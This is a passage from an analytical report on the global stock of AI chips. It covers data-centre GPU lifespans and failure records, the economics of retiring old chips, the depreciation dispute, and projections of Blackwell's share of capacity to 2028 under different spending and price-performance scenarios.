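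A single average delay does not capture some of this variation. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start running immediately. At 2.5-fold annual growth, 60% of the capacity sold would be running, compared with 40% if every chip waited a year.

The number of chips waiting specifically for electricity is harder to estimate. Air Street Press reports that power, land, cooling and permits now limit construction more than chip orders do. In its count, owners were still installing about three times as many Grace-Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) as they were running in July 2026. But the count seems out of date. It lists some 110,000 chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 as still being installed, while Epoch AI estimates that a first batch of 110,000 was online by October 2025 and a second by April 2026. Epoch AI also points out that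 customers won't keep buying chips they can't switch on, so years of rising sales are evidence against a large, permanent backlog, though a backlog of several months is still possible.

### Agreement and conflict with the revenue method

The two methods agree well for Hopper. The February 2025 study implies that owners installed about 2.6 million H100e of Hopper chips during 2024. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's revenue that the company sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips that year. The periods differ by about three months, but this matters little because neither figure is very precise.

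The two estimates conflict on Ampere. Between early 2022 and early 2023, the study's estimate of Ampere capacity rises by 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. An A100's peak 16-bit rate is 312 trillion operations per second, so the increase is equivalent to 1.7 million A100s. The revenue-based estimate for roughly the same year is 820,000 chips of all kinds.

The difference comes mainly from price. Both methods start with $11 billion to $12 billion of chip revenue, but the revenue method implies an average price of nearly $14,000 per chip and the cluster study about $7,000. Epoch AI assumed, from anecdotal evidence, that prices fall 30% a year, so an A100 in mid-2022 would have cost half as much as at its release two years earlier. In Epoch AI's later estimates, the H100's price falls much more slowly.

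The revenue-based figure is therefore probably closer to the truth. Halving the Ampere capacity added after 2021 would lower Ampere's share at the end of 2024 from 21% to about 15% and raise Hopper's from 77% to about 83%. Ampere would also have lost its majority about two months earlier.

The conflict is much larger for Blackwell. The table below converts the index's chip counts to H100e and compares them with estimates from sales, leaving out all chips except these three generations:

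| Shares in mid-2026 | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named clusters, running | 2% | 59% | 39% |
| Named clusters, running or being installed | 1% | 30% | 70% |
| Capacity sold | 2% | 22% | 76% |

Air Street Press concludes from its count that Hopper makes up the installed base and that Blackwell has only begun to arrive. The sales figures make that very unlikely. The named clusters contain about a tenth of the Hopper capacity Nvidia has sold but only about 2% of the Blackwell capacity. Even a six-month delay could not explain so large a difference, because Nvidia had already sold far more Blackwell than Hopper capacity by the end of 2025. The index leaves out cloud companies' undisclosed fleets, and those companies are among Blackwell's largest buyers.

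## How long chips stay in service

Any estimate of installed capacity needs an assumption about how many old chips still run. The available records suggest that data-centre GPUs rarely fail permanently in their first five years, and cloud companies have kept offering several models for seven years or more after launch. The five-year average life in Epoch AI's February 2025 study is therefore probably too short. Retirement barely changes total capacity during a boom, but it has a larger effect on the remaining Ampere and Hopper capacity.

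### Physical, economic and accounting life

A chip's physical life ends when it fails and nobody repairs it. Its economic life ends when the owner would gain by shutting it down or replacing it. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts. A company that pays $30,000 for a chip records a cost of $5,000 a year if it chooses six years, or $10,000 a year if it chooses three.

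Installed capacity falls only when chips fail physically or their owners retire them for economic reasons. A longer accounting life raises reported profit in the early years but doesn't change which chips are running. A chip can work for years after its book value reaches zero, and its owner can also scrap it before then.

Resale ends a chip's service for one owner only. If the buyer installs it in another data centre, it still belongs in the total.

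### The records behind the five-year assumption

Epoch AI based its assumption on two records of GPU failures. The older one comes from the Titan supercomputer, which had 18,688 GPUs and ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 100,000 years of the GPUs' combined running time. In 2016 the GPUs began to fail in an unexpected way, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory traced to corrosion of a resistor on the circuit boards. GPUs far from the cold air supply failed more often.

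Epoch AI takes from this study an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU, which is hard to reconcile with the published data. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) used the records of 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Only 22% of them ever had a serious memory error or lost their connection to the host processor, the two main kinds of failure. If failures struck at random every 2.9 years on average, nearly two-thirds of the GPUs would have had a failure within three years.

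Repeat failures may explain part of the difference. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses the same data but counts only the first failure of each GPU, because one failure can trigger others. An average over all failures would give a shorter interval. Either way, 2.9 years is a poor estimate of how long a Titan GPU lasted. The retirement rate in *GATE* is also based on Titan and has the same weakness.

The second record comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, 268 failures involved GPUs:

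16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days, or about 9 years per GPU

Epoch AI took the geometric mean of 2.9 and 9 years, about 5 years, and used a standard deviation of 1.5 years from the research group AI Impacts. Epoch AI describes the 2.9-year and 9-year intervals as lower bounds on a chip's life, since many failures don't destroy the chip.

Another problem with the method is that the time between failures measures how often chips fail, not the age at which they wear out, and a 54-day record is too short to show what happens in a chip's sixth year. Titan's failures did peak at around three and a half years, but the corroding resistor is a more likely cause than ordinary ageing. Epoch AI's later sales database gives a typical lifespan of three to six years, which is still too low if the evidence below is right.

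### Interruptions and dead chips

The chips in a large training job work in step, so an error on one can stop the whole job. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes "fatal" failures, which require a reset, repair or replacement, from those after which training can resume on the same hardware. For example, a memory error can crash the program running on a GPU but leave the GPU able to start a new program immediately. *Leto* cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training programs alone resolved 73% of failures.

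In *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), the newsletter writer Zeoli instead reports how many cards operators replaced in Delta, an American academic cluster. The counts imply four replacements among 448 A100s in 895 days and two among 608 H100s in 146 days. The table compares these replacements with interruptions in the Llama 3.1 job and in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). The rate for the later job assumes eight GPUs per server.

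| Fleet | Event | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 job, H100 | Interruption involving a GPU | 11 |
| Later job, 32,000 GPUs | Interruption from GPU memory or compute faults | 3 |
| Delta, H100 | Card replaced | 0.8 |
| Delta, A100 | Card replaced | 0.4 |

Interruptions were several times as common as replacements. The H100 replacement rate is based on only two replaced cards, so its 90% interval runs from about 0.15% to 2.6% a year. Even at 2.6%, about 88% of the cards would still be in place after five years.

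That calculation assumes that the rate doesn't rise with age. The best evidence comes from Summit, Titan's successor, where 27,756 V100s ran at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. According to Zeoli, only 0.4% had a double-bit memory error, one of the two failures researchers tracked on Titan. Used chips can also stay in productive service. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that ran for a year. The team had stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected weak ones, and they included 10% extra GPUs to keep the system reliable, so a random batch would probably do worse.

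Newer chips may be less reliable. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, but those H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, so the error rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, but repaired hardware can return to service.

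Failure rates in a new fleet's first months can also be a misleading guide to how long its chips will last. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta introduced AMD's MI350X, the rate of training failures fell by more than half from its peak as engineers fixed problems. Hardware swaps, which Meta tracks separately, are the relevant measure for service life. Comparable replacement figures for Blackwell don't appear to be public yet.

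These records make it look very unlikely that heavily used data-centre GPUs survive for only one to two years, or three at most. Tom's Hardware attributed this popular claim to an unnamed Alphabet architect. GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* quotes a Google statement calling the architect's comments inaccurate. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Goedecke, traces the claim to an anonymous investor's post, which seems to quote a paid interview with the architect.

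### When it pays to retire a working chip

An owner with spare power and space should keep a chip running as long as

rent × fraction of hours rented > electricity + upkeep

The purchase price doesn't matter here, because switching the chip off won't recover it.

Suppose that electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, including cooling, and that upkeep costs $1 an hour per server. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives typical cloud rents and maximum power for eight-chip servers. An A100 server rents for $11.00 an hour and draws 6.5 kilowatts, so it costs $1.78 an hour to run and earns $9.22 after these costs when fully rented. A V100 server rents for $3.76 an hour and costs $1.42 to run, so it earns $2.34. If customers rent each server only half the time and running costs stay the same, the A100 server still earns an average of $3.72 an hour,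 but the V100 server earns 46 cents.

Some V100s are probably already barely worth running. The cheapest V100 offer on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* in September 2026 was 5.3 cents an hour per chip, which would cover only the chip's electricity.

The decision changes when power is the constraint, because an old chip then uses electricity that a new one could use. The owner should replace the old chip if the new chips' extra earnings from the same power exceed the yearly cost of buying them. Epoch AI estimates that yearly cost at 24% of the server's price, which covers repayment and a return to investors. If a B300 server costs $480,000 (eight chips at $43,200 each, plus 38% for the other parts), the yearly cost is about $115,000.

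The table shows what an owner would gain by giving a B300 server the power that older servers now use, assuming every server is fully rented at late-2025 prices.

| Server replaced | Rent per hour | Maximum power | Servers replaced by one B300 server | Extra earnings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $3.76 | 3.5 kW | 4.3 | $248,000 |
| A100 | $11.00 | 6.5 kW | 2.3 | $149,000 |
| H200 | $22.58 | 10.2 kW | 1.5 | $73,000 |
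| B300 | $41.24 | 15.1 kW | – | – |

The B300 server, for example, earns $41.24 an hour, while the 2.3 A100 servers it replaces earn $25.55. The difference is about $137,000 a year, and looking after fewer servers saves another $12,000. Electricity costs don't change because the total power stays the same.

So an owner short of power should have kept H200s and clearly should have replaced V100s. Replacing A100s was worthwhile only if the servers were busy more than about 75% of the time. Selling the old chips would make replacement more worthwhile, though the sold chips might then run elsewhere.

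Old chips may be replaced even when their rents rise, because rents for new chips may rise more. From October 2026 the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100, $5.40 for an H200 and $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At those prices and the same assumed B300 server cost, replacing fully rented H200s would still be slightly unprofitable. Replacing H100s would be clearly profitable if an H100 server draws as much power as an H200 server. These are list prices, and many customers pay less.

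Replacing old chips can improve performance substantially. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), a GB200 cluster achieved 1.9 times the throughput of an H100 cluster with the same power budget. But an owner must be able to buy the new chips and have a building that can power and cool them. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that Chinese data centres are moving from cabinets that supply 7 or 10 kilowatts to liquid-cooled ones that supply 20. A 7-kilowatt cabinet can run an A100 server, but even a 10-kilowatt one can't run a B300 server at full power. Chips in old buildings may therefore stay in service even where the table favours replacement.

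### What owners do with old chips

Large cloud companies have kept GPUs in service well past three years after launch. Zeoli reports that Google and Microsoft retired the K80 about seven years after launch, that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and that Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, at least nine years after launch. Nvidia dropped support for the V100's Volta architecture from its CUDA programming software eight years after launch, which gives owners another reason to retire V100s.

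These ages are measured from a chip's launch, so they overstate the service life of chips bought later. If Microsoft bought some of its V100s in mid-2020, when the A100 succeeded the V100, those chips served for only about five years. An estimate that tracks chips by purchase date should use the shorter figure for them.

The A100 is now at the same stage. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Under Epoch AI's five-year bell curve, more than half of the A100s installed in 2020 would have been retired by then. CoreWeave has A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. But Air Street Press' index lists several A100 fleets that owners were retiring by October 2026.

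Google's own chips seem to last about as long. The research firm Alpine Macro wrote in December 2025 that Google was running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation (cited in Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*).

Rents also gave owners little reason to switch off working chips in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October and that A100 rents rose too, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the H100: $2.74 an hour from an index of completed rentals in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. The price customers paid is the better guide for the economic rule.

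The market for the newest chips had weakened by December. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* describes AI companies reselling rented computing capacity they no longer needed, although rental indices had stayed fairly stable. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s owned by SpaceX, which then looked for new tenants at around $5 an hour, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. The chips would remain part of installed capacity under new users.

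Owners with spare power would keep running H100s until rents fell by about 90%. At $2.74 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server earns about $22 an hour, and with the costs assumed above, it costs about $2.20 an hour to run.

Second-hand prices point to a shorter economic life. Cao and colleagues found that by March 2026 a V100 that had launched at $10,000 sold for $60, and a 40 GB A100 that had launched at $12,000 sold for $1,900. They fitted a curve in which prices fall faster and faster with age:

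P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here P₀ is the launch price and t is the time since launch. For the A100, the fitted values are τ = 61.7 months and β = 4.66. The curve matches the paper's data almost perfectly, but the fit leaves out the first three or four years and is a risky basis for forecasts. Extended to May 2027, the curve would put the A100 at about $180, which is hard to reconcile with rental contracts that run into 2029. The same paper uses a price of $5,800 for an A100 in its cost comparison, probably for the version with more memory.

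Chips with low resale prices may still be running. At $60, a V100 can be worth using where electricity is cheap, and Cao and colleagues conclude that their cluster makes economic sense only in such places. In China, where export controls limit supply, SMM reported an H100 server on sale in September 2026 for 3.4 million yuan. That is 40 times the highest monthly rent in one region, so a buyer would need more than three years of rent to recover the cost. Although this is only one quote, it suggests that the seller expected buyers to count on several more years of service.

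Old chips also keep doing demanding work for years as their share of capacity falls. The Institute for Progress found that recent generations remained in use for training frontier models, the largest of their time, for roughly four years. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a similar median of 3.9 years for five chip designs from the V100 onwards, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. It measured the time from each design's release to the publication of the last model that was trained on it and ranked among the ten largest by training compute.

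Epoch AI excluded any design that had trained such a model in the previous seven months, which probably makes the median too low because it leaves out the longest-serving chips. But the Institute for Progress expects future generations to spend less time at the frontier as Nvidia releases new ones faster. Chips usually have years of work left when frontier training ends. Experts interviewed in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that chips can train large models for only 18 months to three years, but can do lighter work for several more years.

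### The depreciation dispute

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. Ma reports that he called this "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

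Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened their depreciation schedules for servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research, whose analysts expect Nvidia's faster releases to shorten them to about five. From January 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised that of most of its servers to five and a half. Such choices have large effects on profit. In an example from SiliconANGLE (2025), a longer schedule adds about $7 billion a year to one large cloud company's operating income.

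Alpine Macro replied to Burry that software updates had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, that running models doesn't always require the newest chips, and that China would buy whatever older chips it could get. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that demand for models anyone can download and run helps keep older GPUs useful. Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, found that rents in October 2026 were 9% to 143% higher than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies and Ornn sells price data, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. The rents also come from a period of scarce computing capacity, so they don't show what an H100 will earn in 2028.

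Zeoli argues that a six-year depreciation period is not too long, but that chips earn most of their money early. Equal yearly charges would then understate the cost in the first years and overstate it later. Burry could therefore be right that current profits are overstated, even if every chip runs for eight years.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how fast chips lose value, which is a poor guide to when owners remove them. If rents fell from $4 to $1 an hour, a company that had counted on $4 would be badly hurt, but it would still make sense to keep the chip running if the company had spare power. A shortened depreciation schedule would be weak evidence of earlier retirement, and a six-year schedule is no reason to drop six-year-old chips from an estimate of installed capacity. Decommissioning dates and counts of replaced cards are much better evidence.

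## Projecting shares by extrapolating revenue and performance

If spending on AI chips keeps growing about 1.7-fold a year, Blackwell's share of the world's AI computing capacity would fall from half in mid-2026 to about 20% in mid-2028. It would fall to about 29% if spending stayed flat, and to about 40% if spending halved each year. These projections assume a certain pace at which buyers switch to newer chips. Sales of Rubin so far suggest that buyers are switching somewhat faster than assumed, which would lower all three shares.

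### The calculation

The projection extends the accounting identity into the future in six steps.

1. Project how much buyers will spend on AI chips each year.
2. Multiply by projected price-performance to get the capacity they will add.
3. Divide each year's new capacity among generations, using launch dates and the speed at which sales of a new generation ramp up.
4. Add the new capacity to the existing stock.
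5. Subtract the capacity that owners will retire.
6. Divide each generation's capacity by the total.

The example below starts in mid-2026, when companies had sold a total of roughly 32 million H100e. It sets that total at 100, of which Blackwell accounts for 50. The total had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the past year's sales added 100 − 100 ÷ 2.6 = 62.

Price-performance rises 1.5-fold a year, close to the 49% trend that Epoch AI measured. Blackwell provides half of the capacity added in the first year and none of the capacity added in the second. That ramp is purely an assumption. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and no chips retire, the steps are:

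Added in the year to mid-2027 = 62 × 1.7 × 1.5 = 158.1

Added in the year to mid-2028 = 158.1 × 1.7 × 1.5 = 403.2

Total in mid-2028 = 100 + 158.1 + 403.2 = 661.3

Blackwell in mid-2028 = 50 + 158.1 ÷ 2 = 129.1

Blackwell's share = 129.1 ÷ 661.3 = 19.5%

The other two cases differ only in the growth of spending:

| | Spending grows 1.7-fold a year | Spending stays flat | Spending halves each year |
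|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth factor of shipments (G) | 2.55 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Added in the year to mid-2027 | 158.1 | 93.0 | 46.5 |
| Added in the year to mid-2028 | 403.2 | 139.5 | 34.9 |
| Total in mid-2028 | 661.3 | 332.5 | 181.4 |
| Blackwell in mid-2028 | 129.1 | 96.5 | 73.3 |
| Blackwell's share | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| Share of other chips sold before mid-2026 | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| Share of other chips sold since | 73% | 56% | 32% |

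Blackwell's share in mid-2027 is 50% in every case, because it starts with half the stock and gets half the additions. Its share a year later is therefore 50% divided by the factor by which the stock grows in the second year. A sudden cut in spending would probably come after another year of growth, since buyers have already ordered many of the chips they will receive by mid-2027. If spending grew 1.7-fold in the first year and then stayed flat, Blackwell would hold 26% in mid-2028. If spending halved in the second year, Blackwell would hold 34%.

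Retirements would change these figures very little. The world had only about 2.4 million H100e in March 2024, according to a 2026 New York Times article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues. That is 7.5 units on the scale used here. If owners retired all those chips by mid-2028, Blackwell's share would rise by 0.2 percentage points in the fast case and by less than 2 points in the case where spending halves.

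### How fast Rubin replaces Blackwell

Blackwell will probably make up less than half of the capacity added in the first year. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of new capacity, so to reach half, Blackwell would have to make up three-quarters of the capacity Nvidia ships over the whole year. But Rubin may already have provided about 30% of the capacity Nvidia shipped in the quarter to October 2026, Rubin's first quarter of production, and its share should grow.

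Rubin started more slowly than Blackwell as a share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, at about 19% in its first quarter compared with about a third for Blackwell. Nvidia called Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history, which is true in dollars, but the company had become much larger since Blackwell's launch. Limited supply seems to be the reason for the slower start. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress predicted a share of about 20% and said that sales to the largest cloud companies would speed up again as more Rubin systems became available.

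If Rubin's share of Nvidia's capacity shipments rose from 30% to 50%, 65% and then 80% over four quarters, while total shipments grew as in the fast case, Blackwell would make up about a quarter of the first year's additions. It would probably make up a few percent of the second year's, as Hopper did after Blackwell arrived. The table shows how much this matters.

| Blackwell's part of additions (first year, second year) | Spending grows 1.7-fold | Flat | Halves |
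|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0% | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 25%, 0% | 14% | 22% | 34% |
| 25%, 5% | 17% | 24% | 35% |
| 50%, 20% | 32% | 37% | 44% |

A long tail of Blackwell sales has the largest effect when spending grows quickly, because the second year's additions then make up most of the stock. In the fast case, a 20% tail raises Blackwell's share by 12 percentage points, more than the gap between fast growth and flat spending in the first row. Spending far more time on the revenue forecast than on the ramp is therefore probably a mistake.

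### Forecasts of spending

Nvidia's guidance is the most direct evidence on spending. In August 2026 the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which runs from early 2027 to early 2028. It had never before given guidance a full year ahead. In November it raised the figure to 75%, Tom's Hardware reports. If the current quarter goes as Nvidia expects, fiscal 2027 revenue will be roughly $420 billion, and 75% growth would mean roughly $740 billion in fiscal 2028.

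Huang told investors in August that demand would support much faster growth than supply allowed. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, and customers who fear a shortage often order more than they need. Still, the supply side of the forecast can be checked. Nvidia has committed to buy $203 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in fiscal 2028. At the 72% to 73% gross margin it expects, $740 billion in revenue would mean about $204 billion in cost of sales. Some purchases will go into inventory, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the match suggests that Nvidia has already contracted for most of what it plans to sell, though not that customers will pay for it.

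Customers' orders are harder to convert into capacity when the buyer doesn't name the chip generation. Amazon's cloud business plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and mid-2028. They would add about 5 million H100e if they were all Blackwell chips, and 16 million to 25 million if they were all Rubin chips.

Analysts' forecasts add less independent information than you would expect from how many there are. Before the August guidance, analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to grow 44% in fiscal 2028, according to S&P Global (2026). Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* puts the analysts' consensus for that year at around $570 billion, while Nvidia's guidance then implied nearly $700 billion. This disagreement has little effect on projected shares. If spending grew 44% in both years, Blackwell's share in mid-2028 would be 22% instead of 20%.

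The capital spending plans of large cloud companies show whether Nvidia's customers intend to buy that much. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* gives plans for 2026 that add up to $720 billion to $760 billion for the first four companies. Few have published figures for 2027. Alphabet's finance chief said only that the company expected its spending to "significantly increase", as Fortune (2026) reports. Outside forecasts fill the gap, and they differ widely:

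| Forecast | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures cited by Nvidia, August 2026 | Five largest cloud companies | Nearly $800 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | Nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Moody's, late 2026 | Five American companies and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the figures from TrendForce, a market research firm, which had raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports those from Moody's, the credit rating agency.

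Yearly totals hide how much of the growth has already happened. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. That is a yearly rate of about $920 billion. The $1.3 trillion that Nvidia cited for 2027 is about 40% above that rate. Moody's $1 trillion, which it gives as a minimum, is less than 10% above it, so spending could reach that figure even if it stayed almost flat from now on.

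The flat and falling cases therefore deserve some weight. The five companies' spending in that quarter exceeded their operating cash flow by $31.8 billion. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut within six months. However, one company could cut without total spending falling, and none of the 180 technology executives that PYMNTS surveyed planned to reduce their AI budgets. The fast case has the most support of the three for the year to mid-2027, but there is much less evidence for the following year, which determines Blackwell's share in mid-2028.

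Capital spending is also only a rough guide to chip spending. It includes land, buildings and power equipment, and about half of Nvidia's data-centre business now comes from customers other than the largest cloud companies. Using Nvidia's growth rate for the whole market assumes that sales of other designers' chips grow as fast as Nvidia's. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double in 2027, so Google's TPUs and other custom chips may grow faster.

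### The roadmap after Rubin

Nvidia's next product is Rubin Ultra, an upgrade within the Rubin generation, which the company planned to release in 2027. Its rack, called Kyber, would hold 144 chips, twice as many as current racks. But SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that Kyber would arrive in 2028, more than 12 months late, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). James's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to problems with a large circuit board in the middle of the rack and adds that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

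Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that the reply didn't address Kyber. In November Nvidia again said the roadmap was on track. Both accounts could be true if Rubin Ultra ships on time in the existing rack.

The delay affects Blackwell's share in mid-2028 only indirectly, because Rubin Ultra would mostly replace sales of the ordinary Rubin chip, not of Blackwell. If Rubin Ultra arrives late, each dollar spent in the second year will buy less capacity than planned, so total capacity will be smaller and Blackwell's share slightly larger. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is too far off to contribute much by mid-2028.

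Two other products show why a launch date alone isn't enough to project a chip's share. Observer reports that Nvidia expects a version of Rubin for scientific simulation in 2028, which will probably add little to AI capacity. Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long inputs, may reach the market in early 2027. Nvidia recommends pairing one CPX with every Rubin GPU, according to Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*. If many buyers followed that advice, a count of ordinary Rubin GPUs would miss half of the Rubin-generation chips in their systems.

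### Smooth or stepped price-performance

Most of the recent gain in price-performance in Epoch AI's figures came with the switch to Blackwell, so a smooth trend of 1.5-fold a year describes the rise poorly. A projection can instead give each generation its own price-performance and let the average rise as buyers switch.

Nvidia's figures for revenue per gigawatt allow a rough estimate of the next step. The company says its revenue opportunity has grown from about $18 billion per gigawatt of data-centre power with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. A site in Ohio with 4.25 gigawatts would hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts for each. If that figure applies to Rubin, the comparison is:

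| Generation | Revenue per gigawatt | H100e per gigawatt | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $18 billion | 0.7 million | 38 |
| Blackwell | $25 billion | 1.2 million | 48 |
| Rubin | $40 billion | 2.9–4.5 million | 71–111 |

Rubin would offer 1.5 to 2.3 times as much peak 8-bit capacity per dollar as Blackwell, which is 1.26-fold to 1.6-fold a year over the 21 months between their launches. These figures include networking and ordinary processors, which take a growing share of spending, so they show smaller gains than chip prices alone would. They are still much better suited to a projection than Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, which refers to token production rather than the peak rate.

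To compare the two methods, suppose that newer chips offer exactly twice Blackwell's price-performance and that buyers spend a third of their money on them in the first year and all of it in the second. Each dollar spent in the first year then buys 0.67 units of Blackwell capacity and 0.33 × 2 = 0.67 units of newer capacity, so Blackwell makes up half of the additions, as before. In the fast case, buyers add 141 units in the first year and 358 in the second. Blackwell's share in mid-2028 is 20.1%, compared with 19.5% under the smooth trend.

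The choice of method matters more in longer projections. If spending keeps growing 1.7-fold and no better chip arrives in the third year, the stepped method gives a total of 1,208 units in mid-2029, with Blackwell's share at 10%. The smooth trend gives 1,689 units and a Blackwell share of 8%. The stepped method is better when the next launch dates are fairly firm, as Rubin's now is. Beyond the last product with a reliable date, a smooth trend is probably better, because a forecaster using steps would have to invent both the date and the size of each one.

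A lower trend would also change the result only slightly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a historical improvement of about 30% a year and concludes that 70% growth in spending would mean roughly two- to threefold growth in capacity. With a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.5, Blackwell's share in the fast case is 22%.

### When revenue rises because prices do

A chip maker that raises the price of the same product earns more revenue without adding any capacity. If revenue grows by 75% and prices for the same performance rise by 20%, the capacity sold grows by only 46% (1.75 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.46). A forecaster who multiplies revenue by last year's performance per dollar would count the price rise as extra capacity.

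This is a problem for 2027. Kress said in August that new prices would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, because memory had become much more expensive. Nvidia hasn't disclosed the size of the increase, but it expects its gross margin to recover from about 71.5% to about 72.5%. If costs stayed the same, a price rise of about 4% would be enough (28.5 ÷ 0.275 = 103.6, from a starting price of 100). Nvidia expects memory prices to rise further, so the actual increase is probably larger.

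Higher component prices also raise other forecasts. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to approach $920 billion in 2027, partly because more expensive components raise the price of a rack, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Meta gave higher component prices as a reason for raising its spending forecast earlier in 2026.

In the fast case, a one-off 20% price rise at the start would cut the mid-2028 total from 661 to 568 units. Blackwell's share would rise only from 19.5% to 20.4%, because the price rise reduces additions of both old and new generations. Price rises therefore cause much larger errors in forecasts of total capacity than in forecasts of shares.

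The correction applies only to price changes for a given level of performance. If Rubin costs twice as much as Blackwell because it is bigger and faster, the price-performance figure already accounts for that, and correcting for the higher price would count it twice.

### Packaging, memory and power

A revenue forecast can also fail because suppliers can't make the parts. The first check is advanced packaging, the process that joins processor dies to their memory. Nearly all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. Epoch AI has gathered analysts' estimates of its capacity in its *AI Chip Components* dataset:

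| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

If capacity grew evenly between these dates, it averaged about 70,000 wafers a month in the year to mid-2026. If TSMC keeps adding capacity at its 2026 pace, the average for the following year will be about 100,000, or 1.4 times as much. The fast case needs 2.55 times as much new computing capacity, so each packaged wafer would have to provide about 1.8 times as much computing as before.

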